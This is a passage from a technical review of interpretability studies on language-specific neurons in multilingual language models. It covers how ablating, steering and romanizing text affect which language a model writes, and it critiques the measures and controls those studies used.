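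Such an entry can affect everything through normalisation. Before each attention or feed-forward part, Llama models divide the token's vector by the root mean square of its entries. If one entry in a vector of 4,096 is 1,000 and the others are about 1, the root mean square is 15.7, so the ordinary entries shrink to about 0.06. Removing the large entry lowers the root mean square to about 1, which leaves the ordinary entries about 16 times as large as the next layer normally receives. This happens whatever language the text is in, and attention then carries the disturbance to later tokens.

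A neuron that helps produce such an entry can easily end up in a language set. Suppose its activation averages 1,010 on Chinese and 1,000 on English. The difference of 10 ranks it above a neuron that averages 3 on Chinese and 0 on English. Zeroing the first neuron changes its activation by about 1,000 in both languages and may severely damage the model's performance in both. Mean-patching changes its activation by 10 on Chinese and much less on English, which is a good reason to repeat any dramatic zeroing result with mean-patching.

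Size alone doesn't identify these units. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing a handful of known weights raised the perplexity of OLMo-1B 3,663-fold and caused similar collapses in four other models. In five further models, zeroing weights chosen for their size had no measurable effect. Cherilyn and Safaai likewise found that their supernodes overlapped only weakly with the neurons that had the largest activations. The supernodes also varied with the kind of text. The sets for encyclopedia articles, web pages, code and scientific papers shared on average only about 6% of their combined members. If the Persian text comes from an encyclopedia and the Danish text from the web, the most important neurons may differ for that reason alone.

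Multiple-choice tests can miss a collapse of this kind. In OLMo-7B, zeroing the critical weights raised perplexity from 9.6 to about 42,000, but accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The model only had to rank four given answers, which is much easier than writing one. Steady off-target accuracy is therefore weaker evidence of specificity than steady off-target NLL.

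To test whether a few neurons are responsible for the damage, the experimenter can leave the highest-scoring neurons intact and ablate the rest of the set. If the damage disappears, those few neurons were responsible. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues ran this check after finding that changing a single weight in LLaMA-2 13B could raise perplexity from 5.9 to about 83,000. They kept the two most sensitive dimensions and removed the rest of the critical region, which still damaged the model.

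## Steering the neurons

Steering tests whether activating a set of neurons is enough to make a model write in a language it otherwise wouldn't use. In a typical experiment, researchers give the model a prompt it would answer in English, set the model's French neurons to the values they usually have on French text, and check which language it answers in.

### Ways to change an activation

Suppose a French neuron averages 1.1 on French text and has an activation of 0.2 at some token of an English prompt. Researchers have four main options:

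- Replace the activation with the neuron's mean or median on French text, so that it is 1.1 at every token.
- Add the French mean to the current activation, which gives 1.3 here. The neuron still varies from token to token.
- Multiply the activation. A factor of 5 would raise 0.2 to 1.0, but it would leave a gate at zero where it is. A factor of 0 switches the neuron off.
- Raise the French neurons and suppress the English ones at the same time.

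All four usually change only the gate activation $a_j$. The up value $u_j$, which multiplies it, still comes from the English prompt. If $u_j$ is 0.8 on typical French text but −0.3 on the current token, setting the gate to 1.1 makes the neuron contribute −0.33 instead of the usual 0.88. Steering can therefore fail even when the neurons promote French in normal use.

If steering succeeds, the neurons can trigger French output, at least as a group and at the strength tested. They may still have little effect on the output language in normal use. When a user writes in French, for example, attention to the words of the prompt may already determine that the output is in French, and these neurons may add little.

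Making a model write in French by steering neurons doesn't show that those neurons hold any knowledge of French. They may carry only a signal to write in French, while other parts of the network supply the grammar and vocabulary. To test for knowledge, researchers have to measure how good the French is, or how well the model performs tasks in French.

### The first results, in 2024

Kojima and colleagues replaced the activations of each language's 2,000 neurons with their medians on that language. They gave the model an empty prompt, sampled 100 texts, and used an automatic language classifier to count how many were in the target language. These are the percentages, averaged over six languages:

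| Model | No steering | 1,000 highest-scoring neurons | 1,000 lowest-scoring neurons | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM 564M | 9.3 | 80.3 | 38.5 | 88.3 |
| BLOOM 1.7B | 12.3 | 55.0 | 59.5 | 92.7 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 14.5 | 15.3 | 20.5 | 35.7 |

The lowest-scoring neurons have consistently lower activations in the target language, so steering them mostly means turning them down. In BLOOM, steering only these neurons produced Chinese in 89% of texts, compared with 1% when steering only the highest-scoring neurons.

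LLaMA-2 was much harder to steer. Most of its starting average came from English, which it already wrote 83% of the time. For the other five languages, the average rose from 0.8% to 25%, with Chinese reaching 50% and French only 7%.

The classifier checks only the language, so a text can count as a success without making sense. One sample from XGLM with its Spanish neurons steered is a list of South American countries, several of them repeated. Steering gave a better result in a translation example. When asked to translate an English sentence into an unnamed "target language", LLaMA-2 7B repeated the English, but with its German neurons steered, it gave a recognisable German translation.

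Tang and colleagues (2024) also steered models, activating neurons by setting them to their average values and deactivating them by setting them to zero. *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?* (Xie, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes that evidence as small-scale case studies.

### Forcing 21 languages

*Language Arithmetics* compared the operations directly. The researchers translated six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", into 21 languages, and tried to make Llama-3.1-8B answer each one in a different language from the question. They selected neurons with LAPE and tried cuts from 1% to 5%. At 5%, the answer was in the target language this often:

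| Operation | Raising the target only | Also suppressing the source |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the target mean | 43.3% | 55.4% |
| DiffMean | 37.5% | 51.2% |
| Replacing the activation | 32.8% | 42.8% |

DiffMean adds the difference between the average activations on two sets of text. Suppressing the source language improved results by 10 to 14 percentage points with all three operations. The researchers suggest that addition works best because it disrupts the model least. Addition preserves a neuron's variation from token to token, which replacement erases.

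The success rate for each language pair is based on six questions, so one answer changes it by 17 percentage points, and the averages are more reliable. Steering worked better for well-represented languages such as Chinese, Japanese and German than for languages with less training data, which suggests that steering mostly gives access to abilities the model already has.

In a separate test with 70 English questions, the researchers turned off the neurons of widely used languages, one language at a time. The model switched to the next most probable language instead of failing altogether. Suppressing English can therefore cause a switch to another language without any neuron that specifically triggers that language.

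### A rise in probability is not a switch

Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, report success rates above 90%, but they use a different measure. They give a model a sentence about a fact with the answer missing, such as "Dublin is the capital city of", and compare the probabilities of the answer in the source language and in the target language. The quantity they track is

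$$\delta = \ln p(\text{answer in target language}) - \ln p(\text{answer in source language})$$

An example counts as a success if steering raises $\delta$ at all. If the probability of the Chinese answer rises from 0.001 to 0.002 while that of the English answer stays at 0.6, steering has succeeded by this measure, although the model would still almost never write the Chinese answer.

The study covered 18 languages and six models, with the steering test itself run on the three smaller models and 15 of the languages. The most effective operation set each neuron to the highest sentence average it had reached on the target language. Starting from Indonesian and averaging over 14 target languages, this succeeded 96 to 99% of the time, depending on the model. (The paper's own averages are lower because they count Indonesian itself as a zero.)

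Zeroing the target language's neurons still succeeded 44 to 45% of the time, and 84 to 100% of the time for English, even though it should work against the switch. This may be because closed gates often sit slightly below zero, so zeroing them raises them slightly, and this measure counts even a tiny shift. Setting the neurons to their 10th percentile instead brought the average success rate below 20% in all three models.

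Basing the strength on the current sentence also worked less well. Setting every Tamil neuron to its highest activation in the current Indonesian sentence succeeded only 1% of the time in two of the models. If a Tamil neuron's gate stays closed throughout the sentence, even its highest value is close to zero.

Xie and colleagues tested whether such shifts matter in ordinary use. They used four instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. The models sometimes answered in the wrong language even when the prompt named the right one. Xie and colleagues then used Kojima's method to steer the models on question answering and news summaries in six languages.

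The paper reports that steering reduced wrong-language output by 0.83% on average. The 48 results in its table average a reduction of about 2.5 percentage points, but most of that comes from steering BLOOMZ towards Japanese, which reduced wrong-language output from 72% to 25% in question answering and from 85% to 46% in summaries. Without these two results, the average reduction is 0.8 points. Steering sometimes increased wrong-language output, as in BLOOMZ's Indonesian summaries, where it rose from 13% to 34%.

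To find out why steering often failed, the researchers looked at the probabilities of target-language tokens in LLaMA-2 7B's Japanese summaries. Steering usually raised them, but often not enough to make one of those tokens the most probable. For example, if a Japanese token rose from 0.05 to 0.30 while an English token fell from 0.70 to 0.45, the model would still write the English one, because in this experiment it always chose the most probable token. Random sampling would sometimes choose the Japanese token, which could then make further Japanese more likely.

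Steering also changed the content of the answers. Xie and colleagues used a cross-lingual measure to score how similar each Japanese answer was in meaning to a reference answer. In Llama-3-8B, the language changed in 16% of answers, but the content score changed in 37%. The content must therefore have changed in at least 21% of answers without a change of language. About half of the content changes were improvements. Either these neurons do more than select a language, or the intervention also disturbs other processes.

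### Language control and competence

If language neurons held a model's knowledge of a language, raising their activations might improve its performance on tasks in that language. Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo 12B in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*. They trained the models on a task in English, then tested them on the same task in another language while replacing the activations of that language's neurons with fixed values.

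One task was XNLI, in which the model judges how two sentences are logically related. No intervention raised accuracy in Vietnamese, Hindi or Urdu by more than 0.6 points (from 80.5% to 81.1% in Vietnamese), and many lowered it. Training the language neurons further didn't help either, and gave much the same results as training random neurons.

Mondal and colleagues summarise the gains as less than one point. That fits XNLI, but the results varied far more on XQuAD, where the model answers questions about a passage. These are Llama 3.1's scores in Chinese after they set the neurons to their Chinese averages:

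| Neurons selected by | Exact answers, before | Exact answers, after | Word overlap, before | Word overlap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE | 56 | 10 | 77.5 | 62.8 |
| High activations | 56 | 61 | 77.5 | 80.7 |

Steering LAPE's neurons almost eliminated exact answers, but overlap with the correct answers fell much less. The model may often have found the right information but given it in a slightly different form. Steering the neurons chosen by the second selector, which looks for unusually high activations, improved the scores in this case, but no intervention did so consistently across languages and models.

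Other studies found small benefits. *Language Arithmetics* reports improvements of up to 10% in translation scores. Rahmanisa and colleagues increased the activation of each language's own neurons and found average accuracy changes between −0.76 and +1.27 points, depending on the model and task. Increasing the activation of another language's neurons usually lowered accuracy, with average drops of up to 7.19 points.

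These findings are compatible if the neurons affect which language the model writes in more than its competence in that language. In translation, an answer in the wrong language scores badly even if the model interpreted the source sentence correctly, so steering the model into the right language can raise the score directly. XNLI only requires choosing a label, so a stronger tendency to write in Hindi doesn't help if the model's difficulty is in understanding Hindi.

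The null result doesn't prove that the neurons hold no knowledge of the language. Replacing their activations with constants also removes information that varies between sentences, and Mondal and colleagues suggest that this disrupts computations the task needs. That loss could cancel any benefit from raising the neurons. Adding to the activations, as *Language Arithmetics* did to improve translation, would be a fairer test. Even if scores improved, the model might only be using existing knowledge more reliably. Steering controls the output language far better than it improves competence, which is good evidence that the output language can change without a matching change in competence.

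### English neurons that work in opposite directions

In September 2026, *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* reported that English neurons fall into two groups with different effects. The researchers divided the English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B by the sign of their average activation on English text, then steered the model between English and six other languages, using 400 text samples per language.

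Each test changed two sets of neurons at once. The researchers set the source language's neurons to their average on other languages and the target language's neurons to their average on the target language. The scores are the fraction of outputs in the intended language:

| English neurons used | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| 68 with a positive average on English | 0.96 | 0.15 |
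| All with a negative average on English | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 68 highest-ranked with a negative average | 0.43 | 0.76 |
| LAPE's 61 English neurons | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The neurons active on English could switch the model into English but rarely out of it. The English neurons with a negative average on English could do both. Using only 68 of them worked just as well, so the size of the set doesn't explain the difference. The difference was clearest for French. Setting the French neurons to their French average and turning down the active English neurons never produced French, while turning up the English neurons with a negative average produced it in 90% of cases.

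To move the model into English, an experimenter turns the positive neurons up and the negative ones down, and does the opposite to move it out. With sets of equal size, each group had a larger effect when turned up than when turned down. The researchers interpret the negative neurons as a separate circuit for leaving English, but a simpler description is that turning neurons up works better than turning them down.

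The scores for switching into English need a further comparison because Llama often defaults to English. Suppressing the French neurons might be enough to make it switch, regardless of what is done to the English neurons. A run that changes only the source language's neurons would show how much of the 0.96 depends on the English neurons. This is less of a concern for switches out of English, since the model has no comparable tendency to move from English into French or Indonesian.

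Steering also confirmed that neurons shared between Chinese and other languages are important. In a related test on FLORES text, the researchers tried to switch Llama-3.1-8B from six other languages into Chinese. They succeeded 14% of the time on average when they used only single-language neurons, and 76% when they included the multi-language neurons.

### Strength and layer

Each of these studies had to choose how strongly to steer the neurons, and the same strength can have very different effects in different models. Wu and colleagues examined this problem in their August 2026 audit, where they steered towards 24 concepts, such as Paris or Einstein, by adding a direction to the token's vector. They didn't steer language neurons, but the measurement problems are the same.

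Suppose an experimenter adds a vector of length 10 in two models. If the token's vector has length 50 in one and 200 in the other, the push amounts to 20% of the vector in the first model and 5% in the second. Wu and colleagues therefore express the strength $c$ as a fraction of the length of the token's vector $h$:

$$h' = h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

Here $d$ is the steering direction, and dividing by its length $\lVert d\rVert$ keeps only its orientation. In the Qwen3 models, the same raw coefficient moved the token's vector by 12% to 27% of its length, with no clear relation to model size. With raw units, a fixed layer and a simple measure of success, larger models appeared easier to steer. Correcting any one of these three choices removed the trend. The corrected estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate increase in ease of steering with model size.

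For language neurons, the equivalent measure is the total shift that steering causes in the token's vector. If steering changes neuron $j$'s product by $\Delta z_j$, and $w_j$ is its output vector, the shift in one layer relative to the token's vector is

$$c = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_j \Delta z_j\, w_j \big\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

This shift depends on the directions of the neurons' output vectors as well as the number of neurons. Two thousand neurons whose output vectors point in different directions may move the token's vector less than 50 whose vectors point the same way.

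In the audit, the effect of steering peaked at low or intermediate strength and then declined, because stronger steering degraded the model's output in general. If one set of neurons peaks at $c = 0.5$ and another at $c = 2$, comparing them at only one of those strengths will favour the set that peaks there.

The effect of steering also depends on the layer. For every Qwen3 model in the main analysis, the best of the three layers tested was about 80% of the way through the network. This was also the deepest of the three, but a wider sweep on four models also found that the effect peaked in late layers. The researchers had first chosen a single layer by hand, two-thirds of the way through, but it gave erratic results.

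To choose the settings fairly, Wu and colleagues divided their 24 concepts into four groups. They tried 15 combinations of layer and strength on three groups, chose the one with the largest average effect, and measured its effect on the fourth. They repeated this until each group had been left out once. As with a selector's settings, choosing and testing on the same examples would overstate the effect. For language neurons, the held-out examples could be new prompts, or new languages if the aim is to find settings that work across languages.

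The audit also required steering to pass three checks. Steering along the intended direction had to raise the probability of the target words relative to those for a control concept, steering along the control concept's direction had to do the reverse, and steering along random directions had to do neither. For languages, this would mean checking that steering French neurons raises the probability of French words relative to Spanish ones, that steering Spanish neurons does the reverse, and that steering random neurons does neither.

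When the neuron most selective for a concept was held at a high value, the output degraded and the concept did not appear. Steering with a direction built from the whole token vector did produce the concept.

### Comparing equal budgets

A larger intervention is more likely to change the output, so a fair comparison also has to use interventions of the same size for each method. Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) control for this in their test of Neural FOXP2, a method for making Hindi or Spanish the default language of LLaMA-3 8B.

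The method steers features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to represent the token's vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. It selects features that respond more to Hindi than to English and that make Hindi tokens more likely when pushed. It then pushes these features towards their usual values on Hindi and reduces the part of their activity associated with English.

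The researchers measured success on prompts that don't clearly specify a language. For each of the first few tokens, they added up the probabilities of all Hindi tokens and subtracted the total for English tokens. This gives a score between −1 and 1:

| Intervention | Hindi minus English |
|---|---|
| None | −0.55 |
| Instruction to answer in Hindi | −0.23 |
| Same number of random features | −0.49 |
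| Selected features, without the restricted directions | −0.01 |
| Full method | 0.30 |

Steering random features changed the score by 0.06, compared with 0.85 for the full method. This control steers the same number of features, but not necessarily by the same amount. The method shifts each feature by its average difference between Hindi and English, which is probably small for most random features, so they may have been shifted much less than the features in the full method.

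Saha and colleagues used separate development data to choose the largest steering strength that kept task performance and meaning within set limits. Steering towards Hindi raised Spanish by only 0.03, so the method doesn't simply move the model away from English. But the paper words some results as expectations, so it is harder to tell how thoroughly the researchers ran each check.

The method changed the model's default language without improving its general ability. The abstract reports gains in translation, question answering and other tasks, but the main results table shows a change of −0.01 in the overall task score. The researchers distinguish a model's default language from its proficiency in that language, and say that steering can't supply knowledge the model never learned.

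### Culture vectors that carry across languages

A model can also write in one language while reflecting a different culture. For example, it may answer in fluent Turkish but give the answer an American would expect. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2026) found that adding a sentence such as "I live in Turkey" greatly increased the number of culturally appropriate answers, so the models had the relevant knowledge but often didn't use it.

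They then tried to produce the same effect by steering Gemma-2-9b-it. They ran the model on questions with and without the sentence about the country, and subtracted the average token vector without it from the average with it:

$$v = \text{mean}(h \mid \text{country stated}) - \text{mean}(h \mid \text{no country stated})$$

They added a multiple of $v$ to the token vectors at one layer while the model generated its answer. This shows that a culture direction exists, but it doesn't identify the neurons that produce it, because the method changes the whole vector.

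In the 2025 preprint, each question has two possible answers, one American and one from the culture being tested. A model that guesses would choose the local answer half the time. These are the percentages of local answers:

| Culture | Local language only | Vector from English prompts | Vector from translated prompts | Country stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bangladesh | 62.1 | 65.6 | 77.7 | 88.3 |
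| France | 59.7 | 64.3 | 67.2 | 89.5 |
| Russia | 55.1 | 77.6 | 74.4 | 85.8 |
| Turkey | 56.0 | 69.9 | 70.1 | 91.3 |

The vectors built from English prompts also worked in the other languages, which suggests that the model represents part of the cultural context separately from the language of the prompt. But the effect varied widely. The English vector closed 73% of the gap between the first and last columns for Russia, but only 13% for Bangladesh. Stating the country worked better in every case.

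The vectors also transferred between tasks. One built only from questions about personal names raised the share of local answers about cities from 42.6% to 66.7%. On CulturalBench, an existing set of cultural knowledge questions, it raised the score only from 75.2% to 76.9%. The vector may therefore help more with choosing a typical local name or city than with recalling detailed cultural knowledge.

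Because the wrong answer was always American, a vector could also succeed by favouring any answer that isn't American. Veselovsky and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice questions whose options came from different cultures. For each culture, they averaged the vectors of the other cultures, and adding the result gave a similar improvement. A preference for non-American answers wouldn't be enough to choose correctly among several non-American options, so this finding counts against that explanation. However, they describe the evidence for a universal vector as preliminary.

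Steering did have one advantage over naming the country in the prompt. When the model wrote short stories, naming the country made them more alike, while steered stories stayed almost as varied as those written without either. An automatic judge also rated the steered stories less stereotypical. The researchers think this is because the vector acts only on generated tokens at a fairly late layer, whereas a sentence in the prompt affects the whole computation.

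## Separating language from script and vocabulary

A neuron selected for Hindi may respond to something that accompanies Hindi rather than to the language itself, just as a Persian neuron may respond to Arabic letters. Hindi text differs from English in its letters (Devanagari instead of Latin), its tokens and its most frequent words. In ordinary text these differences always occur together, so ablation can't separate their effects. More text or stricter random controls wouldn't help, because the differences would still occur together.

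Altered text can break the link. This table shows how strongly three hypothetical neurons would respond to four kinds of text, and so where ablating them should do damage:

| The neuron responds to | Hindi | English | Hindi in Latin letters | Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari letters | High | Low | Low | High |
| Common Hindi words in their usual spelling | High | Low | Low | Medium |
| Hindi in any spelling | High | Low | High | Low |

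The Hindi and English columns are the same for all three neurons. Romanized Hindi, which is Hindi written in Latin letters, distinguishes the neuron for Hindi itself from the other two. Marathi, a related language that uses Devanagari and shares part of its vocabulary with Hindi, helps distinguish the letter neuron from the word neuron.

### Romanized and shuffled text

In April 2026, *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* applied this idea to Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. The researchers took the same FLORES+ sentences in eleven languages and romanized them with a program, once with diacritics (as in ā) and once without. They ran LAPE separately on the native text and on each romanized version. They also applied a variant of LAPE, from *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025), to features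 from sparse autoencoders.

To compare the set $A$ selected on native text with the set $B$ selected on romanized text, they used the Jaccard index, the share of all selected neurons that are in both sets:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The neurons selected for native-script text were largely different from those selected for romanized text. The overlap index was typically below 0.3, with values of around 0.11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.25 in Llama-3-8B. Removing the diacritics alone changed many of the neurons selected for romanized text.

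The index is lower than the fraction of each set that is shared. If two sets of 100 neurons have 40 in common, the index is 40/160, or 0.25. An index of 0.11 corresponds to about 20 in common. Both overlaps are far above chance, since two random sets of 500 among the roughly 131,000 neurons of Llama-3.2-1B would share about two. The paper calls the sets nearly disjoint, which fits the smaller model better than the larger one.

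For the second test, the researchers shuffled the words within each sentence, which destroys word order but keeps the letters, the words and their frequencies. The selection changed much less, with an index of about 0.6, and often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts. Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so a shuffle that splits text at spaces would leave most of their sentences unchanged. But Korean and Russian use spaces, and their neurons were stable too, so the neurons seem to depend little on sentence structure. Shuffled Hindi still has both Hindi words and Devanagari letters, so the test can't separate vocabulary from script.

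### A change in selection without a change in response

LAPE scores each neuron by comparing how often it fires in each language, and in the romanized run all eleven languages were in Latin letters. A neuron could therefore leave the Hindi set even if its response to Hindi stayed the same. Suppose it fires on 40% of Hindi tokens in either script, but rarely on Urdu in its usual Perso-Arabic script. Everyday Hindi and Urdu are very similar, so it might fire on 35% of romanized Urdu tokens. Its entropy would then rise, and LAPE might drop it from the Hindi set.

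Romanizing hardly changes English text, yet LAPE selected some of the study's English neurons only in the native run. These neurons must have dropped out of the selection in the romanized run because the text in the other languages changed. A neuron for Latin letters would behave this way, since it would fire mainly for English and Spanish in the native run and for every language in the romanized one.

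The same effect complicates the researchers' conclusion that romanized text has a separate region in the model. They based this on romanized Hindi sharing almost no neurons with English. But in the romanized run, LAPE would reject any neuron that fires for all Latin-script text, so neurons for Latin letters could not appear in the overlap.

A more direct test would keep the neurons selected on Hindi in its native script and record their firing rates on romanized Hindi. The SAE features have a further problem, because the selection rule kept only features that were active in at least 98% of the sentences in some language. This favours surface features, since letters and very common words can appear that often but less common grammatical constructions can't.

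### Ablating the stable and unstable neurons

The researchers then compared neurons that LAPE selected in both scripts with neurons it selected only in the native script. On Hindi text, they replaced the neurons' activations with their English means, and on English text with their Hindi means. These are the resulting perplexities on 100 FLORES+ examples, divided by the perplexity of the intact model:

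| Text | LAPE selected the neurons in | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Both scripts | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| English | Native script only | 1.50 | 0.82 | 5.21 |
| Hindi | Both scripts | 1.05 | 1.06 | 2.23 |
| Hindi | Native script only | 0.31 | 7.74 | 0.68 |

Random sets of the same size gave ratios between 0.95 and 1.00 in the two Llama models.

For the shuffling experiment they used zeroing instead. The ratios for random sets are in brackets:

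| Text | LAPE selected the neurons in | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Both word orders | 1.12 (0.95) | 0.93 (0.99) | 3.05 (0.31) |
| English | Original order only | 0.96 (1.04) | 0.83 (0.99) | 0.80 (0.31) |
| Hindi | Both word orders | 2.79 (1.06) | 4.35 (1.02) | 1.11 (0.95) |
| Hindi | Original order only | 1.08 (0.95) | 0.86 (1.02) | 0.40 (2.56) |
| French | Both word orders | 1.12 (1.03) | 0.96 (0.96) | 1.55 (0.95) |
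| French | Original order only | 0.94 (0.96) | 0.87 (1.02) | 1.26 (1.40) |
| Chinese | Both word orders | 1.22 (0.96) | 1.24 (0.99) | 0.84 (0.15) |
| Chinese | Original order only | 0.94 (0.98) | 0.93 (0.98) | 0.08 (3.15) |

The clearest result is for Hindi in the Llama models, where zeroing the neurons that survived shuffling multiplied Hindi perplexity by 2.8 and 4.3. In Llama-3-8B, the same ablation slightly lowered perplexity on English and affected French no more than a random ablation did. The Gemma results are hard to use because the random ablations had such different effects. For Chinese, zeroing one random set cut perplexity to 15% of normal, and zeroing another tripled it.

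With its shuffle-stable neurons ablated, Llama-3.2-1B sometimes switched script in the middle of a Hindi word. For instance, it began the name "Lockwood" with a Devanagari letter and finished it in Latin letters. The researchers did not see this after random ablations, which suggests that some of the shuffle-stable neurons help to keep the pieces of a word in one script.

The paper's main text and appendix draw conflicting conclusions from the tables. According to the main text, neurons matter most when they are stable under changes of script or word order, but according to the appendix, neurons stable under romanization are not important for generation and script-specific ones matter most. The Llama results for romanization support the appendix, while Gemma's Hindi result, where the stable neurons more than doubled perplexity, supports the main text.

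The number of neurons in each group may explain much of the pattern. If the sets selected on native and altered text are equal in size, an index of 0.11 means that 20 of every 100 neurons are still selected after romanization and 80 are not. An index of 0.6 means that 75 are still selected after shuffling and 25 are not. In the Llama models, the group that was probably larger had the larger effect in all four romanization comparisons and in six of the eight shuffling comparisons, all but English and French in Llama-3-8B. The random controls match each set in number, but not in layer or size of change, and changing random neurons has so little effect in these models that the controls can't correct for the difference in group size. The two experiments also used different replacement values, so a comparison between them would be uncertain even if the groups were equal in size.

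### Perplexity that falls after ablation

Replacing the activations of the native-only Hindi neurons with their English means cut the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B to 0.31 of normal. The researchers found that the output had often switched from Hindi to fluent English, which is easier for the model to predict, so the lower perplexity does not show that it got better at Hindi. In Llama-3-8B, the same replacement raised perplexity 7.7-fold, which the researchers attribute partly to switches into other languages, such as Bengali.

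A switch to English can lower perplexity if the experimenter scores the model's own continuation. For a model that averages 3 nats per token on its Hindi and 2 nats on its English, the switch multiplies perplexity by $e^{-1}$, or 0.37. If the experimenter scores a fixed Hindi sentence instead, the switch raises perplexity, because English words take probability away from the Hindi tokens. When a Hindi token's probability falls from 0.20 to 0.02, its surprisal rises from 1.6 to 3.9 nats.

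The paper describes its measure as perplexity on FLORES+ examples, which suggests that the text was fixed. If so, the fall in perplexity needs another explanation. The intact models may have been confidently wrong, in which case an ablation could lower perplexity just by making them less confident. The reported ratios and differences imply that the intact Llama-3.2-1B had a perplexity of around 2,350 on English and 2,600 on Hindi, and that Llama-3-8B started near 250 and 200. Cherilyn and Safaai measured 6.2 for the similar Llama-3.1-8B on ordinary text, so something in the evaluation probably made the text unusually hard to predict. Zeroing random neurons in Gemma also cut English perplexity to 0.31 times its starting value, and nothing suggests that a change of language was responsible.

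The two Hindi results therefore show that the native-only neurons have a large effect, but not that the effect is on Hindi. An experimenter can separate a change of script from a loss of Hindi by splitting the surprise of each token on fixed text:

$$-\ln p(\text{token}) = -\ln P(\text{Devanagari}) - \ln p(\text{token} \mid \text{Devanagari})$$

$P(\text{Devanagari})$ is the total probability of all Devanagari tokens. Suppose it falls from 0.95 to 0.10, while the correct token's share of it only moves from 0.21 to 0.20. The surprise of the correct token rises by about 2.3 nats, and nearly all of the rise comes from the choice of script. Among Devanagari tokens, the model still predicts the correct one almost as well as before. This method works only if the tokeniser has whole Devanagari characters, and some newer tokenisers split them into bytes.

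### Rare spellings and unfamiliar tokens

Romanized text is much rarer in training data than native text for most of these languages, and the tokeniser cuts it into different pieces. A model might use different neurons for it simply because it has hardly learned to read it. To test this, the researchers had the models translate native and romanized sentences into English, after eight examples. They scored the translations with BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning to a reference:

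| Language | Llama-3.2-1B, native | Llama-3.2-1B, romanized | Llama-3-8B, native | Llama-3-8B, romanized | Gemma-2-9B, native | Gemma-2-9B, romanized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| Hindi | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.53 |
| Chinese | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Urdu | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Japanese | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.19 |

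The paper treats this as proof that data sparsity doesn't cause the low overlap. That is reasonable for Russian in the larger models, which translate it almost as well in Latin letters, but not for Japanese or Urdu, or for Hindi in Llama-3.2-1B, the paper's main model. In response to the objection that tokenisation causes the low overlap, the researchers point out that overlap stays low in the middle layers, far from the input. The effects of an unfamiliar tokenisation may persist that far, though, so this makes the objection less likely without ruling it out.

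Serbian is a better test because people write it in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and a program can convert one into the other without loss. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) compared the SAE features active at the end of each of 30 sentences in five Gemma models. The features for the same sentence in the two scripts had an average Jaccard index of 0.58, against 0.28 for unrelated sentences. The same-sentence average rose from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest.

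A larger study followed in June. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used 300 sentences and added Russian, which shares the Cyrillic script. These are the averages across the layers of Gemma-3-27B:

| Pair of sentences with the same meaning | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Serbian in Cyrillic and in Latin letters | 0.73 |
| English and an English paraphrase | 0.63 |
| Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 |
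| English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 |

Changing the script had less effect than changing the language, which seems to be the opposite of the romanization result. Cyrillic Serbian takes about 15% more tokens than Latin Serbian, but the difference in token count explained only 3% of the variation in overlap. This rules out the number of tokens as the cause, but not which tokens are used, since those differ between the scripts in every sentence. In Llama-3.1-8B, the overlap between the scripts was lower, at 0.48.

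Both lines of work can be right, because Karne counted all active features, not only those that favour a language. In a middle layer, about 22 features were active per text. An index of 0.73 between two sets of 22 means they share about 19, most of which probably concern the content of the sentence. The three that differ in each set could include every feature that LAPE would have selected.

Rarity is also a problem in Serbian, because about 70% of Serbian web text is in Latin letters, by one estimate. In a late layer, features that responded to a sentence's content in both English and Russian failed to respond to it 26% of the time in Latin Serbian and 35% of the time in Cyrillic Serbian. Karne suggests this reflects how often the model saw each form in training.

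### Shared words and neuron overlap

Measures of overlap have a more general weakness, which is that the same word tends to activate the same neurons whatever it means. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested this on English sentences in nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. They chose 407 words with two unrelated senses, such as "bank", and compared neuron activations at the word itself for four kinds of sentence pair:

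| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money) twice | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| Different word | "bank" and a synonym | Two unrelated words |

In all nine models, pairs that shared only the word were more similar on average than pairs that shared only the meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average cosine similarities were 0.117 and 0.076. To express the gap as a fraction of the full range, they used

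$$R_{\text{lex}} = \frac{M_{\text{same word only}} - M_{\text{same meaning only}}}{M_{\text{both}} - M_{\text{neither}}}$$

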